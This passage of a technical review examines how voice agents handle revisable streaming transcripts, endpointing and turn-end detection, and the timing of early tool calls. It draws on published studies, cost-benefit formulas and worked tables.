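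An example from Huang and colleagues shows why the interval between outputs matters. A user says "I have two cats", and the recogniser produces a new result every 80 ms. It outputs "I have to" twice, "I have too" twice, and then "I have two" twice. LocalAgreement-2 would wrongly confirm "to" because two successive results contain it. With a result every 160 ms, the recogniser would output each wrong version only once, and the rule would confirm "two".

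*WhisperPipe* (2026) uses a stricter version. If successive results agree perfectly on a long enough beginning, it commits to that beginning at once. Otherwise, it requires two agreements across three results.

In the tests in *MFLA* (2025), local agreement was more accurate than waiting for a fixed amount of further audio. But its delay is hard to control. *Simul-Whisper* (2024) points out that words are output only when the beginning shared by successive partial results grows, so using shorter pieces of audio doesn't directly shorten the wait.

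### Recent measurements

Whetten, Imtiaz and Kennington (2023), in *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition in an Incremental Setting*, proposed counting the words a recogniser revokes per second of processing time. They compared six recognisers on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Google's service revoked 4.6 words per second and Microsoft's 0.7. Mozilla's DeepSpeech, when run on all the audio so far at each step, revoked one word every 80 seconds but took 1.4 seconds to process each word. Because the measure uses processing time, a slower recogniser gets a better score for the same number of revokes.

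They also calculate "edit overhead" differently, dividing the number of revokes by the number of edits, which gives 3/8 for the "forty five" example. Baumann and colleagues' original measure counts both the revoke and the earlier add as unnecessary edits, so it is twice as high. Google's 27.9% would be about 56% on that measure.

Greater accuracy can mean more revisions. When Whetten and colleagues ran Meta's Wav2Vec on all the audio so far instead of short overlapping pieces, its word error rate fell from 10.6% to 4.0%, but its revokes rose from 0.14 to 1.9 per second. Another recogniser, Vosk, improved on both.

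The newest revision figures are much lower. In *Alignment-Path Distillation from Non-streaming ASR-LLMs for Streaming Speech Recognition*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of a recogniser built on a language model, in Chinese and English. They revised 2.5 to 4.0 words or characters per 100 in the final transcript, and output text an average of 124 to 132 ms after the matching sound ended. Versions trained with the method that reduced recognition errors made more revisions than the matching versions trained without it.

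By comparison, the 90.5% overhead in 2009 works out to nearly 500 revokes per 100 words. Part of the improvement comes from producing output less often. Sphinx-4 could change its output every 10 ms, while Jia and colleagues' system processes audio in 240 ms pieces. Shangguan and colleagues found that showing results every 200 ms instead of every 50 ms cut the number of unstable words from 14 to 4 per 100, and words appeared only 75 ms later on average.

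Jia and colleagues also don't count an update that only completes the last English word. By that rule, a change from "six" to "sixty" is not a revision, although an agent could already have sent $6. Developers using such figures to judge the risk of early calls should count changes to names, dates and amounts separately.

Huang and colleagues trained a recogniser that never changes text it has released. They first ran an existing model on longer and longer pieces of each recording. After each piece, they found the longest stretch of output so far that matched the start of the final transcript. They then trained their recogniser to output that text, and to emit a "wait" marker when the next word was still uncertain.

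Across 13 English and Chinese test sets, the adapted model had an average error rate of 5.8% when it held back its latest token (a word or part of a word) and 6.4% when it held back nothing. The original model's error rate was 5.2% with the complete audio. Three commercial services that may revise their partial results had error rates of 6.0 to 8.3%. Holding back the token added a few tenths of a second to the average delay. The fastest setting kept the average delay below half a second, not counting computation or network time.

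If a recogniser never revises its partial results, the agent doesn't have to handle revoked words. But if the recogniser outputs "fifty" when the user said "fifteen", no later revision will reveal the mistake.

### Noise and other voices

Noise can make a recogniser less accurate without making it less stable. Baumann and colleagues added white noise to their recordings at levels from hardly audible to so loud that the speech was barely understandable. The word error rate rose, but the edit overhead hardly changed. White noise is steady, so traffic or a television might have a different effect. Still, an agent can't assume that a stable transcript is accurate.

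*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how noise can lead an agent to take the wrong action. For example, noise can turn "fifteen Oak Street" into "fifty Oak Street", and the agent sends a package to the wrong address. Noise can also cover the start of a correction. If the user says "fifty, sorry, fifteen" and the agent misses "sorry", the request seems complete after "fifty".

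They also cite a study by Laskar and colleagues, who turned written requests into speech and added noise. The agents' tool calling changed only modestly. But written requests rarely contain mid-sentence corrections, so the study provides little evidence about whether agents miss corrections in noisy speech.

The agent may also act on the wrong person's words, even when the recogniser gets every word right. Ivry and colleagues cite evidence that voice assistants can mistake a bystander's interjection for the user's own correction. The microphone can also pick up the agent's own voice. Kennington and colleagues suggest tracking who is speaking, or filtering the system's own speech out of the input, as partial remedies.

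*Beyond Fresh Starts* (2026) reports that silences and short acknowledgements such as "mm-hmm" also make streaming recognition worse. Most voice agents reset the recogniser between utterances, which discards useful context and causes extra errors at the start of the next utterance. Keeping that context improved accuracy, especially in the first words. This matters for agents that act early, because they have little besides those words to rely on.

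### When the speaker changes the word

Suppose a recogniser handles "Find a flight to Rome, sorry, Milan" perfectly, adding each word once and revoking none, so the edit overhead is zero. "Rome" is correct, and it becomes more stable by every measure as the user goes on talking. An agent that relied on smoothing, agreement or stability scores would trust it, even though the user changes the destination to Milan a second later.

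The agent can learn of a self-correction only from the words that follow, and some recognisers remove them. *Recognising Conversational Speech* compared transcripts of people describing puzzle pieces and found that Google's service filtered out many self-corrections and made errors around others. Where one speaker said "his front uh his le- the the the back", it output "the front of theater". Sphinx-4 kept more of the discarded words, although it made over twice as many errors overall. Removing these words makes a transcript easier to read, but if a user says "Rome, sorry, Milan" and the agent has already searched for Rome, it needs the "sorry" as well as the "Milan" to know that the user has replaced the city rather than added a second one.

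## Deciding whether the user has finished

An agent could avoid searching for Rome by waiting until the user has finished the request, including the correction. To do that, it has to tell the end of a turn from a pause within one. If the user stops to check a calendar after "Rome on June 1", the silence at first sounds the same as the silence after a finished request.

### The silence threshold

The standard method is a timer. A voice activity detector classifies each moment of audio as speech or non-speech, and the system declares an endpoint once the silence has lasted for a set time. A longer threshold cuts off fewer people who pause but makes everyone wait longer for a response.

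Suppose an agent handles 100 turns, half of them answers to yes/no questions and half answers to open questions such as "What can I do for you?" No turn contains more than one pause, and after each turn the user stays silent until the agent replies. The pauses within turns have this made-up distribution:

| Length of the pause | Yes/no answers (50 turns) | Open answers (50 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 s | 3 | 22 |
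| 0.5 to 1 s | 1 | 9 |
| over 1 s | 0 | 4 |

The agent cuts in on every pause that outlasts the threshold, and at the end of every turn the user waits for the full threshold:

| Threshold | False cut-ins | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 + 9 + 4 = 14 | 0.5 s |
| 1 s | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 s |
| 0.5 s after yes/no questions, 1 s after open ones | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.75 s |

Using two thresholds costs one more cut-in than waiting a full second every time, and saves a quarter of the delay.

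### Thresholds that depend on context

Raux and Eskenazi (2008), in *Optimizing Endpointing Thresholds using Dialogue Features in a Spoken Dialogue System*, applied this idea to Let's Go, a telephone service that gave bus times to the public in Pittsburgh. The system's fixed threshold of 700 ms cut callers off in about 4% of turns. They analysed 18,013 turns to find out which silences were likely to be final. After a word such as "yes" or "sure", 96% of silences ended the turn, compared with 82% otherwise. Silences ended the turn 70% of the time in answers to open questions, and 65% of the time when they began three seconds or more into a turn.

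Their method sorts silences into groups by such features and gives each group its own threshold. The thresholds are optimal when allowing one more false cut-in would save the same total waiting time in every group. If one more cut-in would save more time in one group than in another, the developer could lower the threshold in the first group and raise it in the second, and callers would wait less in total with no extra cut-ins.

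On recorded calls, this reduced the delay by up to 24% at the same cut-in rate. The most useful information was whether the words so far answered the system's question. Prosody (the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech) added nothing once the system had the other features, perhaps because it is hard to measure on noisy phone lines.

In live use, the median delay, including the time to produce a reply, fell from 957 to 561 ms. It fell from 965 to 324 ms after requests for confirmation but rose slightly after open questions, from 993 to 1,047 ms. The live results cover only delay, so the faster version may also have cut more callers off.

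### Weighing a cut-in against a silence

A year later, Raux and Eskenazi (2009), in *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems*, replaced the thresholds with a comparison of costs. Let P be the current probability that the caller has finished, and t the length of the silence so far in milliseconds:

expected cost of speaking now = (1 − P) × C_cut

expected cost of waiting = P × C_gap × t

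The system takes the turn once speaking costs less than waiting. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formulas are clear.)

P rises during the silence, because most pauses within a turn are short. Let p be the probability when the silence began and m the average length of a pause within a turn. If pause lengths follow an exponential distribution, as they roughly did in the Let's Go calls, Bayes' rule gives:

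P = p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−t/m))

Putting this into the two costs, the system speaks when

t > (C_cut / C_gap) × ((1 − p) / p) × e^(−t/m)

In the live test, C_cut was 5,000 and C_gap was 1, so a false cut-in counted as much as five seconds of silence. With an average pause of 500 ms, the system would wait 870 ms if p were 0.5, 480 ms if p were 0.8, and 300 ms if p were 0.9.

For the first 200 ms of silence, before the detector registers a pause, a separate rule sets the penalty for waiting at a constant 500. Under this rule, the system speaks as soon as P exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. A "yes" after a yes/no question can raise P above that threshold immediately. On recorded calls, the system ended 30 to 40% of turns before the detector registered a pause.

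At a cut-in rate of 5%, the new rule shortened delays on the recordings by 40% compared with a fixed threshold. A ten-day live trial compared 171 calls using the new rule with 148 using a fixed threshold of 555 ms. The new rule shortened the average delay by 193 ms. Its cut-in rate was also 1.5% lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

These gains didn't require an accurate classifier. After open questions, the model misclassified 35% of silences, compared with 38% for always guessing the more common outcome. After other questions, it was no better than guessing. But the rule needs only probabilities, and the model's were more informative than a constant guess.

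Raux and Eskenazi gave all cut-ins the same penalty, but noted that the penalty might depend on what the user has said. For an agent with tools, it should also depend on what the agent will do next. If a false endpoint before a booking carries ten times the usual penalty, the wait at p = 0.9 rises from 300 ms to about 900 ms.

### Predicting the end of a turn

The rule works better when the estimate of p is more accurate, and speakers give several kinds of clue. Gravano and Hirschberg (2009) studied recorded task-oriented dialogues in *Turn-Yielding Cues in Task-Oriented Dialogue* and found that the likelihood of the listener trying to take the turn rose linearly with the number of prosodic, acoustic and syntactic cues.

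In the Let's Go calls, the last vowel before the end of a turn tended to be quieter and to fall in loudness. Syntax also helps, since a turn can't end after "Find a flight to", which is grammatically incomplete. Whether an answer is complete in meaning depends on the context. "Rome" is a complete answer to "Where are you going?" but not to "What can I do for you?"

The position of these clues varies between languages. Turkish puts the verb last, and its suffixes show whether the sentence is complete. *TurnTurk-GPT* (2026) cut the last word of each turn to its first four letters, and its detector's average precision fell by 32 to 44%. Shortening a random word inside the sentence changed average precision by about 2% at most.

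TurnTurk-GPT is a Turkish version of TurnGPT, which adds a token for a change of speaker to an ordinary language model. The model learns from dialogues to predict the next token, so the probability it gives to the speaker-change token after each word is an estimate of how likely it is that the turn is over. This probability should be close to zero after "Find a flight to" and higher after "Rome".

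Voice activity projection uses audio instead. *TASTE2* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict when each of the two speakers will be talking in the near future. Nobody has to label the training data, because the next moments of each recording show who spoke when. The model can predict before a silence starts, so a system can use it to anticipate the end of a turn, much as people do.

### Endpointing by meaning in commercial systems

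*JEV-VAD* (2026) defines semantic endpointing as predicting from the speech itself whether the user has finished, instead of treating any long silence as the end of a turn. Several companies now offer it, though silence timers remain common. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* lists silence detection as the default for its speech-to-speech agents, and the sample settings use a silence of 500 ms.

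In OpenAI's optional semantic mode, a classifier estimates the probability that the user has finished, and the system waits longer when that probability is low, such as when the user trails off with "uhhm". *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection.SemanticVad*, a page of code documentation, gives maximum waits of 8, 4 and 2 seconds for low, medium and high "eagerness". OpenAI's *Client Secrets* reference page warns that this mode may be slower overall.

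These defaults affect published comparisons. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, kept each framework's default, so it tested OpenAI's Realtime models with a silence timer and Pipecat with a learned detector.

Independent tests suggest that the detectors help less than their descriptions imply. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz et al., 2026) tested three text-based detectors at 1,211 silences in Turkish video calls. Given one real turn end and one pause, LiveKit's multilingual detector scored the turn end higher only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. TurnTurk-GPT, which the same group built, did so 64% of the time, or 59% for speakers it hadn't been trained on.

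Bayrak and colleagues also simulated the delays. A fixed timer had to wait 1.38 seconds to interrupt no more than 10% of the pauses, and adding TurnTurk-GPT's score shortened the wait by only about 0.1 seconds. Four timing measures, such as how long the speaker had held the floor, predicted turn ends slightly better than the words did and required almost no computation. Combining them with the words improved the predictions further on held-out recordings.

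The calls came from only six people, who were talking to each other and not to an agent, so the exact figures may not carry over. LiveKit has also released a newer detector than the one tested. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026) cites a 2025 LiveKit blog post that credits an improved model with 39% fewer interruptions. Developers would need to check any such figure in the language and type of conversation their agent will handle.

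The training data can matter as much as the design. *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* (Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small audio detector twice, once on single requests to machines and once on conversations between people in call centres. On call-centre turns, the detector trained on requests declared the end too early 71.5% of the time, compared with 19.1% for the one trained on conversations. The conversational recordings contained about 60% more pauses per utterance, so the second detector had more examples of pauses that did not end a turn.

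The better detector was also slower, with a median delay of 190 ms compared with 20 ms. Sharon and colleagues tuned each detector's threshold on the test recordings, so both would probably do worse in real use. The conversational version also ended the turn too early less often on short voice commands, 29% compared with 41%. A detector that scores well on clean single requests may therefore still interrupt people who pause.

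### Provisional endpoints

An agent doesn't have to choose between replying now and doing nothing. It can start preparing a reply when the user has probably finished, and deliver it only when it is more certain. Deepgram's *Optimize voice agent latency with Eager End of Turn* describes this design for Flux, the company's speech recogniser. The developer sets two confidence thresholds, and Flux sends three kinds of message:

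- EagerEndOfTurn: the user has probably finished, so the agent starts drafting a reply.
- TurnResumed: the user has gone on speaking, so the agent discards the draft.
- EndOfTurn: the user has almost certainly finished, so the agent delivers the reply.

Suppose the user pauses after "Find a flight to Rome on June 1". Flux may send EagerEndOfTurn, and the agent starts drafting a reply about Rome. When the user says "sorry, Milan", Flux sends TurnResumed and the agent drops the draft before the user has heard any of it. If the agent had relied on a single end-of-turn signal, sent at the same pause, it would have interrupted the user with a reply about the wrong city.

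Deepgram guarantees that the transcript at EndOfTurn matches the one at the last EagerEndOfTurn. If the words change in between, it sends TurnResumed first. An agent that follows these messages therefore never delivers a reply drafted from an outdated transcript, although the final transcript may still contain recognition errors.

Eager mode is off by default, and Deepgram recommends plain EndOfTurn for most developers. Deepgram estimates that eager mode saves 100 to 200 ms and needs 50 to 70% more language-model calls, which means roughly one discarded draft for every one and a half to two turns. The time saved is small compared with the waits of over two seconds in the freight experiment. Lowering the eager threshold starts drafts sooner, but Deepgram warns that it also causes more false starts.

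Deepgram also suggests the eager mode for agents whose replies involve tool calls. With tool calls, more of the wait can overlap with the silence, but the agent should still hold calls that change state, such as making a booking, until EndOfTurn, because discarding the draft reply doesn't undo them.

*Two-pass Endpoint Detection for Speech Recognition* (Raju, Khare and colleagues at Amazon, 2024) describes an endpointer in which one model proposes an endpoint and a second model verifies it. This gave a better balance between early cut-offs and delay on both voice-assistant requests and conversational speech, whichever model was used to propose endpoints.

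### Who gets cut off

An average cut-in rate can hide large differences between users. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an Apple endpointer on recorded commands from 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter. Apple had set it to cut off 3% of utterances from the general population, but it cut off 23.8% of utterances from this group. For seven of the people, it cut off more than half. The rate was highest for people with frequent blocks, in which speech stops partway through a word or sentence.

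In a separate survey of 61 people who stutter, 41% said that voice assistants cut them off often or always. One said of these interruptions, "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse." Being cut off can therefore make a speaker more likely to be cut off again.

The evidence is thinner for other groups. *Evaluating Older Users' Experiences with Commercial Dialogue Systems* (2019) notes that older speakers tend to pause more often and for longer, which may trigger timeouts. They also correct themselves more often, so a false endpoint is more likely to leave an agent with a value they were about to change. *See what I'm saying?* (2020) found clear differences in how native and second-language speakers wake voice assistants and manage turns with them. Neither finding includes a truncation rate to compare with the 23.8%.

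In the smart-speaker study *Too Slow to Be Useful?* (2022), almost all users complained of being cut off when they paused, but those used to Alexa had less trouble. A developer who tests an agent mainly on colleagues, who are likely to be used to voice agents, will probably underestimate the problem.

Lea and colleagues then raised the confidence that the endpointer needed before it stopped listening. They chose three new settings using recordings from a different group of people with mild, moderate or severe stutters, and tested them on all 5,370 utterances from the 41 participants:

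| Setting | Utterances cut off | Median delay | Delay exceeded in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

The mild setting removed about four fifths of the cut-offs but added 1.2 seconds to the median delay. Few people who never pause would want that delay, so it is better to choose the setting for each user. The agent could also learn it during the conversation. Raux and Eskenazi's 2008 system already used the length of a caller's earlier pauses. That information improved the average result only a little once the system had the other features, but a few callers could still have benefited a lot.

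Provisional endpoints could remove much of the added delay. Suppose the language model takes 0.8 seconds to write a reply and the agent starts drafting after 0.45 seconds of silence. The draft is ready at 1.25 seconds, before the mild setting confirms the endpoint at 1.67. The user then waits about 0.4 seconds longer than with the general setting and no drafts, whereas the mild setting without drafts would add about 1.2 seconds.

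On devices with a suitable button, users can hold it down while they speak and release it to end their turn. All 27 survey participants with such a device found this useful, mostly because the assistant could no longer cut them off, and some said they felt less rushed.

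## Deciding when enough has been heard to start

An agent deciding when to call a tool has to judge the content of the request as well as the silence after it, because even a perfect endpointer only detects when the turn ends. In "Find a flight to Milan on June 3, if it isn't too much trouble", the request is complete well before then. A user who says only "I need to get to Milan" has finished the turn without giving a date.

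In the traditional design, the dialogue manager decides when the system has heard enough to start. Kennington and colleagues point out that an incremental manager has to decide when to act as well as what to do, often while more speech is arriving. In their survey, they found plenty of work on incremental recognition and language generation, but very little on this decision.

### Would hearing more help?

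DeVault, Sagae and Traum (2009), in *Can I finish?*, trained a classifier to predict whether waiting for the rest of an utterance would improve a system's understanding of it. Their data came from a negotiation exercise in which a trainee, playing a US Army captain, tries to persuade two virtual characters, a doctor and a village elder, to move a clinic. The system interprets each utterance by choosing one of 136 ready-made frames, which are lists of attributes and values such as "event: deliver, theme: power generator".

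The recogniser made about 54 errors per 100 words, but the frames chosen from complete utterances still had an F-score of 0.76 out of 1. The F-score combines the share of output attributes that were correct with the share of correct attributes that appeared in the output.

A longer paper by the same three researchers, *Incremental Interpretation and Prediction of Utterance Meaning for Interactive Dialogue* (2011), measures how early the meaning becomes predictable. They trained a separate model for partial results of each length from one to ten words. The F-score was 0.67 after four words and 0.71 after five, in a corpus where the average utterance had 5.9 words. A model trained only on complete utterances scored 0.58 and 0.66 on the same partial results.

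Understanding doesn't improve steadily, as one of their examples shows. The user asks, "Elder, do you agree to move the clinic downtown?"

| Time | Partial result | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | elder do you | 0.83 |
| 1.2 s | elder to you d | 0.50 |
| 1.6 s | elder do you agree to | 0.83 |
| 1.8 s | elder do you agree to move the | 0.91 |
| 2.2 s | elder do you agree to move the clinic to | 0.83 |
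| 2.8 s | elder do you agree to move the clinic downtown | 0.91 |

At 1.8 seconds, before hearing "clinic" or "downtown", the system chose the same frame that it chose at the end. It could do this because it had only 136 meanings to choose from, but no system can work out a destination such as "Milan" from "Find a flight to".

The classifier was a decision tree with five inputs: the number of partial results so far, the number of words, the most probable frame, the probability of that frame, and how widely the probability was spread over the alternatives. DeVault and colleagues tested it by cross-validation on 6,068 partial results from 449 utterances. When it predicted that waiting wouldn't help, it was right 88% of the time, but it identified only 52% of the moments when waiting wouldn't help. It made this prediction at some point in 79% of the utterances, on average 1.6 seconds before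 the user finished.

The 88% is too optimistic for an agent that acts at the first opportunity. It covers all the partial results, including those near the end of an utterance, where there is little left to wait for. At the first positive prediction in each utterance, the results were worse:

| Understanding at that point, compared with waiting for the end | Share of utterances |
|---|---|
| completely right instead of completely wrong | 2.5% |
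| somewhat better | 7.3% |
| the same | 62.4% |
| somewhat worse | 17.1% |
| completely wrong instead of completely right | 10.7% |

By this count, acting early did no harm in 72% of cases.

A system can correctly judge that waiting won't help and still misunderstand the user. The 2011 paper notes that the classifier may have detected an utterance that the system would never understand. In a prototype, the virtual doctor used the classifier to finish the user's sentences. It produced a completion for 190 utterances, but the chosen frame was entirely right in only 103 of them. After "we can provide", it predicted "a vehicle" when the user was about to offer a well for the village. An agent with tools therefore also needs to estimate how likely its current interpretation is to be right. If that estimate is low and more speech is unlikely to raise it, the agent should ask the user a question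 instead of calling a tool.

### A picture-matching game

In *So, which one is it?*, Paetzel, Manuvinakurike and DeVault (2015) tested early decisions in live conversation. They built Eve, an agent that plays a picture-matching game by voice. The human player sees eight pictures and describes the highlighted one. Eve has the same eight pictures and says "Got it!" when it has chosen one. The game has four timed rounds of 45 to 60 seconds, and each correct picture earns the player two cents.

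Eve's decision rule has two thresholds. If the probability of its best guess is above the confidence threshold, Eve commits to that guess. If it has spent longer on the picture than the give-up threshold allows, it asks to skip. Otherwise it keeps listening.

To set the thresholds, Paetzel and colleagues replayed recordings of human pairs and worked out what Eve would have done with each combination of thresholds. In one recording, the speaker says "uh okay a rock uh falling apart on one side". With a confidence threshold of 0.3, Eve would commit correctly after "a rock", at 2.72 seconds. Saying "Got it!" takes another 0.5 seconds and the player's click 0.25, so the point takes 3.47 seconds. For each set of pictures and each version of Eve, they chose the combination that scored the most points per second.

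The live study had 125 participants. Fifty of them played in human pairs, and 25 played with each version of Eve:

| Partner | When it processes the speech | Mean earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Human | | $0.36 |
| Eve, fully incremental | recognises and decides during speech | $0.33 |
| Eve, partly incremental | recognises during speech, decides after a pause | $0.25 |
| Eve, non-incremental | recognises and decides after a pause | $0.23 |

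The fully incremental version scored significantly higher than the other two and not significantly lower than the human pairs. The other two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In this game, a faster recogniser helped little unless the agent could also decide while the user was still speaking.

Participants rated the fully incremental version as more efficient than the other two. They also felt it understood them better, although all three versions used the same language understanding. Paetzel and colleagues suspect that quick responses made people more confident that Eve had understood. User ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent that acts early acted on the right request.

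The best thresholds differed between versions of Eve. For pictures of pets, the fully incremental version waited up to 8 seconds for a confidence of 0.7, while the non-incremental version gave up after 2 seconds unless its confidence exceeded 0.89. An agent that can't respond until the user pauses takes a bigger risk when it keeps listening, because the user may talk for a long time without adding anything useful. The fully incremental Eve could listen a little longer and decide again. A developer who makes an agent incremental should therefore retune its thresholds.

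Eve could guess early because a wrong guess did little harm. In simulated play with the pet pictures, it scored 0.185 points per second, compared with 0.069 for the human pairs, but it got fewer pictures right (182 compared with 227). *Using Reinforcement Learning to Model Incrementality in a Fast-Paced Dialogue Game* (Manuvinakurike, DeVault and Georgila, 2017) later replaced the thresholds with a policy learned by trial and error, which did even better in offline simulations.

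### Running part of a program early

In *Online Semantic Parsing for Latency Reduction in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Zhou, Eisner and colleagues (2022) described a system that can start function calls before the user has finished. It turns each request into a small program, in which some calls need the results of others. For "Add a pool party with Barack Obama for tomorrow at 9:00 AM", it can start looking for Obama in the user's contacts as soon as it has the name. Requests in their two datasets can involve up to seven slow calls that have to run one after another.

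After each new word, Zhou and colleagues' system predicts the complete program and runs the parts whose estimated probability exceeds a fixed threshold. They tried two ways of predicting the program. In one, they trained the parser on unfinished sentences, with a placeholder for the words still to come. In the other, a language model completed the sentence and an ordinary parser processed the result.

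One example shows how the threshold works. After "What is my", the parser guessed that the user wanted their next calendar event, but gave this a low probability. After "supervisor", it switched to looking up the user's manager with much higher confidence, before the user said "'s name".

The system waited until the end of the request to run any function with side effects. Other functions could start early, which cut the wait for the final result by 30 to 63%, depending on how long the functions took and how many unneeded calls the developer would accept. That number of unneeded calls can be large. One analysis allowed three per request, when the average request required only 1.9 slow calls.

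These figures come from simulations in which the parser took no time and always received the correct words. Real partial hypotheses would cause more wrong calls. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a language model that invents the end of a sentence may insert text memorised from other users' data. The placeholder avoids this, and they consider that version closer to being ready for production.

### Calling tools while listening

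*SHANKS* works directly on speech, which it cuts into four-second chunks. While the user speaks one chunk, the model reasons silently about the earlier ones and can call tools. On travel requests that used Booking.com's services, it successfully completed 56.9% of the tool calls before the user had finished speaking.

The reasoning always lags the speech by at least four seconds. Someone who says only "Find a flight to Milan on June 3" will probably have finished before the reasoning starts. Shorter chunks would reduce the lag but also leave less time to reason about each one. A model with 7 billion parameters can write about 320 tokens in four seconds on one A100 graphics processor.

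*Stream RAG* (Arora, Khan and colleagues, 2025) studies spoken questions that need a web search or a lookup in a database of facts. In its fixed-interval version, the model writes a query after every block of speech, and the searches run in parallel. When the user finishes, the system uses the earliest query whose results match those of the query based on the whole question. For web searches, it compares the top five documents. The answer then draws on the same results it would have used if the system had waited, but most of the searches are wasted.

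In the model-triggered version, the model learns to send a new query only when the added speech would change the results. A new query stops the previous search, so only one runs at a time. With Qwen2.5-7B as the model, this version gave the following results:

| Version | Synthetic speech: correct answers | Wait | Human speech: correct answers | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 11.1% | 1.3 s | 13.1% | 1.2 s |
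| Tools after the question | 26.3% | 5.9 s | 26.9% | 5.4 s |
| Tools during the question | 34.2% | 5.3 s | 37.4% | 3.6 s |

The wait is the time to the first token of the answer. Arora and colleagues report that starting early saved 20.7% of the time spent on tools when the speech was synthetic and 53.4% when it was human. The earlier start probably doesn't explain the extra correct answers, because the version that started early was also trained to answer from search results.

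The model could also fail to correct a bad early query. If it misheard the start of "Who founded Rare Beauty in 2019?" and searched for "Red Bull founder", it might not send another query. Arora and colleagues added deliberately wrong earlier queries to the training data so that the model would learn to recover.

### The earliest actionable point

Peng and colleagues object that such systems learn their timing from substitutes, such as a language model's judgement or a change in the query. In *Heard Enough to Act*, they instead label the "earliest actionable point", the moment when each call becomes fully determined.

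For the synthetic dialogues, GPT-5.5 wrote 900 task templates in 48 domains, and a program filled in the names, dates and other values. Two sessions of a DeepSeek model then played the user and the agent. A speech synthesiser turned the scripts into 786 hours of audio, and an alignment tool recorded when each word was spoken.

Another language model proposed the tool calls and their timing. Automatic checks then removed calls that could not run and corrected or delayed others, keeping 53,492 of the 140,595 proposed calls. Since the checks could only move a call's timing label later, some requests may have been clear earlier than their labels suggest.

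Peng and colleagues then trained a version of Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts audio, to make a decision every 0.6 seconds. While the user is speaking, it outputs one of four states:

- WAIT: there is not yet enough to act on.
- UNSURE: a tool seems likely, but details are missing.
- READY: the tool and its arguments are clear.
- HOLD: the model has already made a decision in this turn and should not repeat it.

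HOLD is there to prevent duplicate calls, but the model can still output READY again for a correction or a second tool.

They compared this model with a system that waited for the end of each turn and then let a language model decide whether to call a tool. The test had 1,499 user turns, of which 292 needed a call according to the labels. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| System | Turns with a call | Call needed | Call not needed | Needed calls missed |
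|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, best precision | 418 | 171 | 247 | 121 |
| Waiting, recognised text | 789 | 261 | 528 | 31 |
| Waiting, perfect text | 751 | 261 | 490 | 31 |

The early system's calls were spurious 59% of the time, which Peng and colleagues say is not precise enough for an agent to commit to a call. But 65 to 67% of the waiting systems' calls were spurious, so acting early can't fully explain the spurious calls. Even with a perfect transcript of the complete turn, the language model called tools on 490 turns where the labels had none. The model may call tools too readily, or the labels may leave out some reasonable calls. The early system's main disadvantage was that it missed almost four times as many needed calls.

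A call made on the right turn can still have the wrong content, but the model that decides when to start doesn't have to be the one that writes the call. When the early model was READY within 1.2 seconds of the labelled moment, it got the whole call exactly right only 17% of the time. When it instead passed its partial transcript to a larger language model, the rate rose to 54%, and the larger model chose the right tool in 83% of cases and gave the right value for 71% of arguments. On the τ²-bench tasks, the rate rose from 0% to 68%.

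Transcribing the speech so far also seems to help the model decide. A version that output only its decision had a precision of 12% for READY and UNSURE combined, compared with 33 to 35% for the versions that also produced a transcript.

Correct calls saved an estimated average of 1.8 to 2.0 seconds on the generated dialogues and 1.1 seconds on τ²-bench. On the generated dialogues, though, about half of the correct calls started only at the end of the turn and saved no time, while those that started earlier saved a median of 2.6 seconds. All of these results come from a single training run on synthetic speech.

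### Weighing the time saved against the mistakes

Zhou and colleagues used the same probability threshold for every function, and acknowledged in a footnote that this isn't optimal. Even when two calls are equally likely to be useful, one may save more time if it proves useful, or waste more work if it doesn't.

A better rule takes both into account. Let p be the probability that the finished request will need this exact call. Let T be the average number of seconds that an early start saves when the call is right, and let C be the cost of a wrong call, expressed as the number of seconds the user would be willing to wait to avoid it. Starting early is worthwhile if

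p × T > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + T)

Raux and Eskenazi similarly compare speaking with waiting in their turn-taking rule. Here are the results for a flight search and a ticket purchase, using the early system's precision of 0.41 and a saving of 2 seconds. The penalties for mistakes are made up. A useless search counts as 0.1 seconds of waiting, and a wrong ticket counts as an hour, including the cancellation fee and the call to the airline.

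| | Flight search | Ticket purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving | 0.41 × 2 = 0.82 s | 0.41 × 2 = 0.82 s |
| Expected cost | 0.59 × 0.1 = 0.06 s | 0.59 × 3,600 = 2,124 s |
| Precision needed | 5% | 99.94% |
| Start early? | yes | no |

At this precision, starting early is worthwhile only if a mistake is less bad than 1.4 seconds of waiting. If an unwanted spoken remark is as bad as five seconds of waiting, the weight Raux and Eskenazi gave a false cut-in, the agent would need a precision of 71% before speaking early.

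If one user in 50 changes a detail after the request first seems complete, p can't be higher than 98% at that point, even with perfect speech recognition. That is well below the 99.94% the purchase needs.

For the search, the calculation above overstates the benefit of starting early in two ways. The precision of 0.41 measures only whether the turn needed some call, not whether the agent chose the right one. If 54% of those calls were exactly right, p would be about 0.22. An early start also can't save more time than the agent would spend choosing and running the call after the turn. If that takes one second, the average saving falls to about half a second, because roughly half of the correct calls don't start early. The expected saving is then 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11 seconds and the expected loss is 0.78 × 0.1 = 0.08 seconds. Starting a slow search early still makes sense, but starting a fast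 one early saves almost no time.

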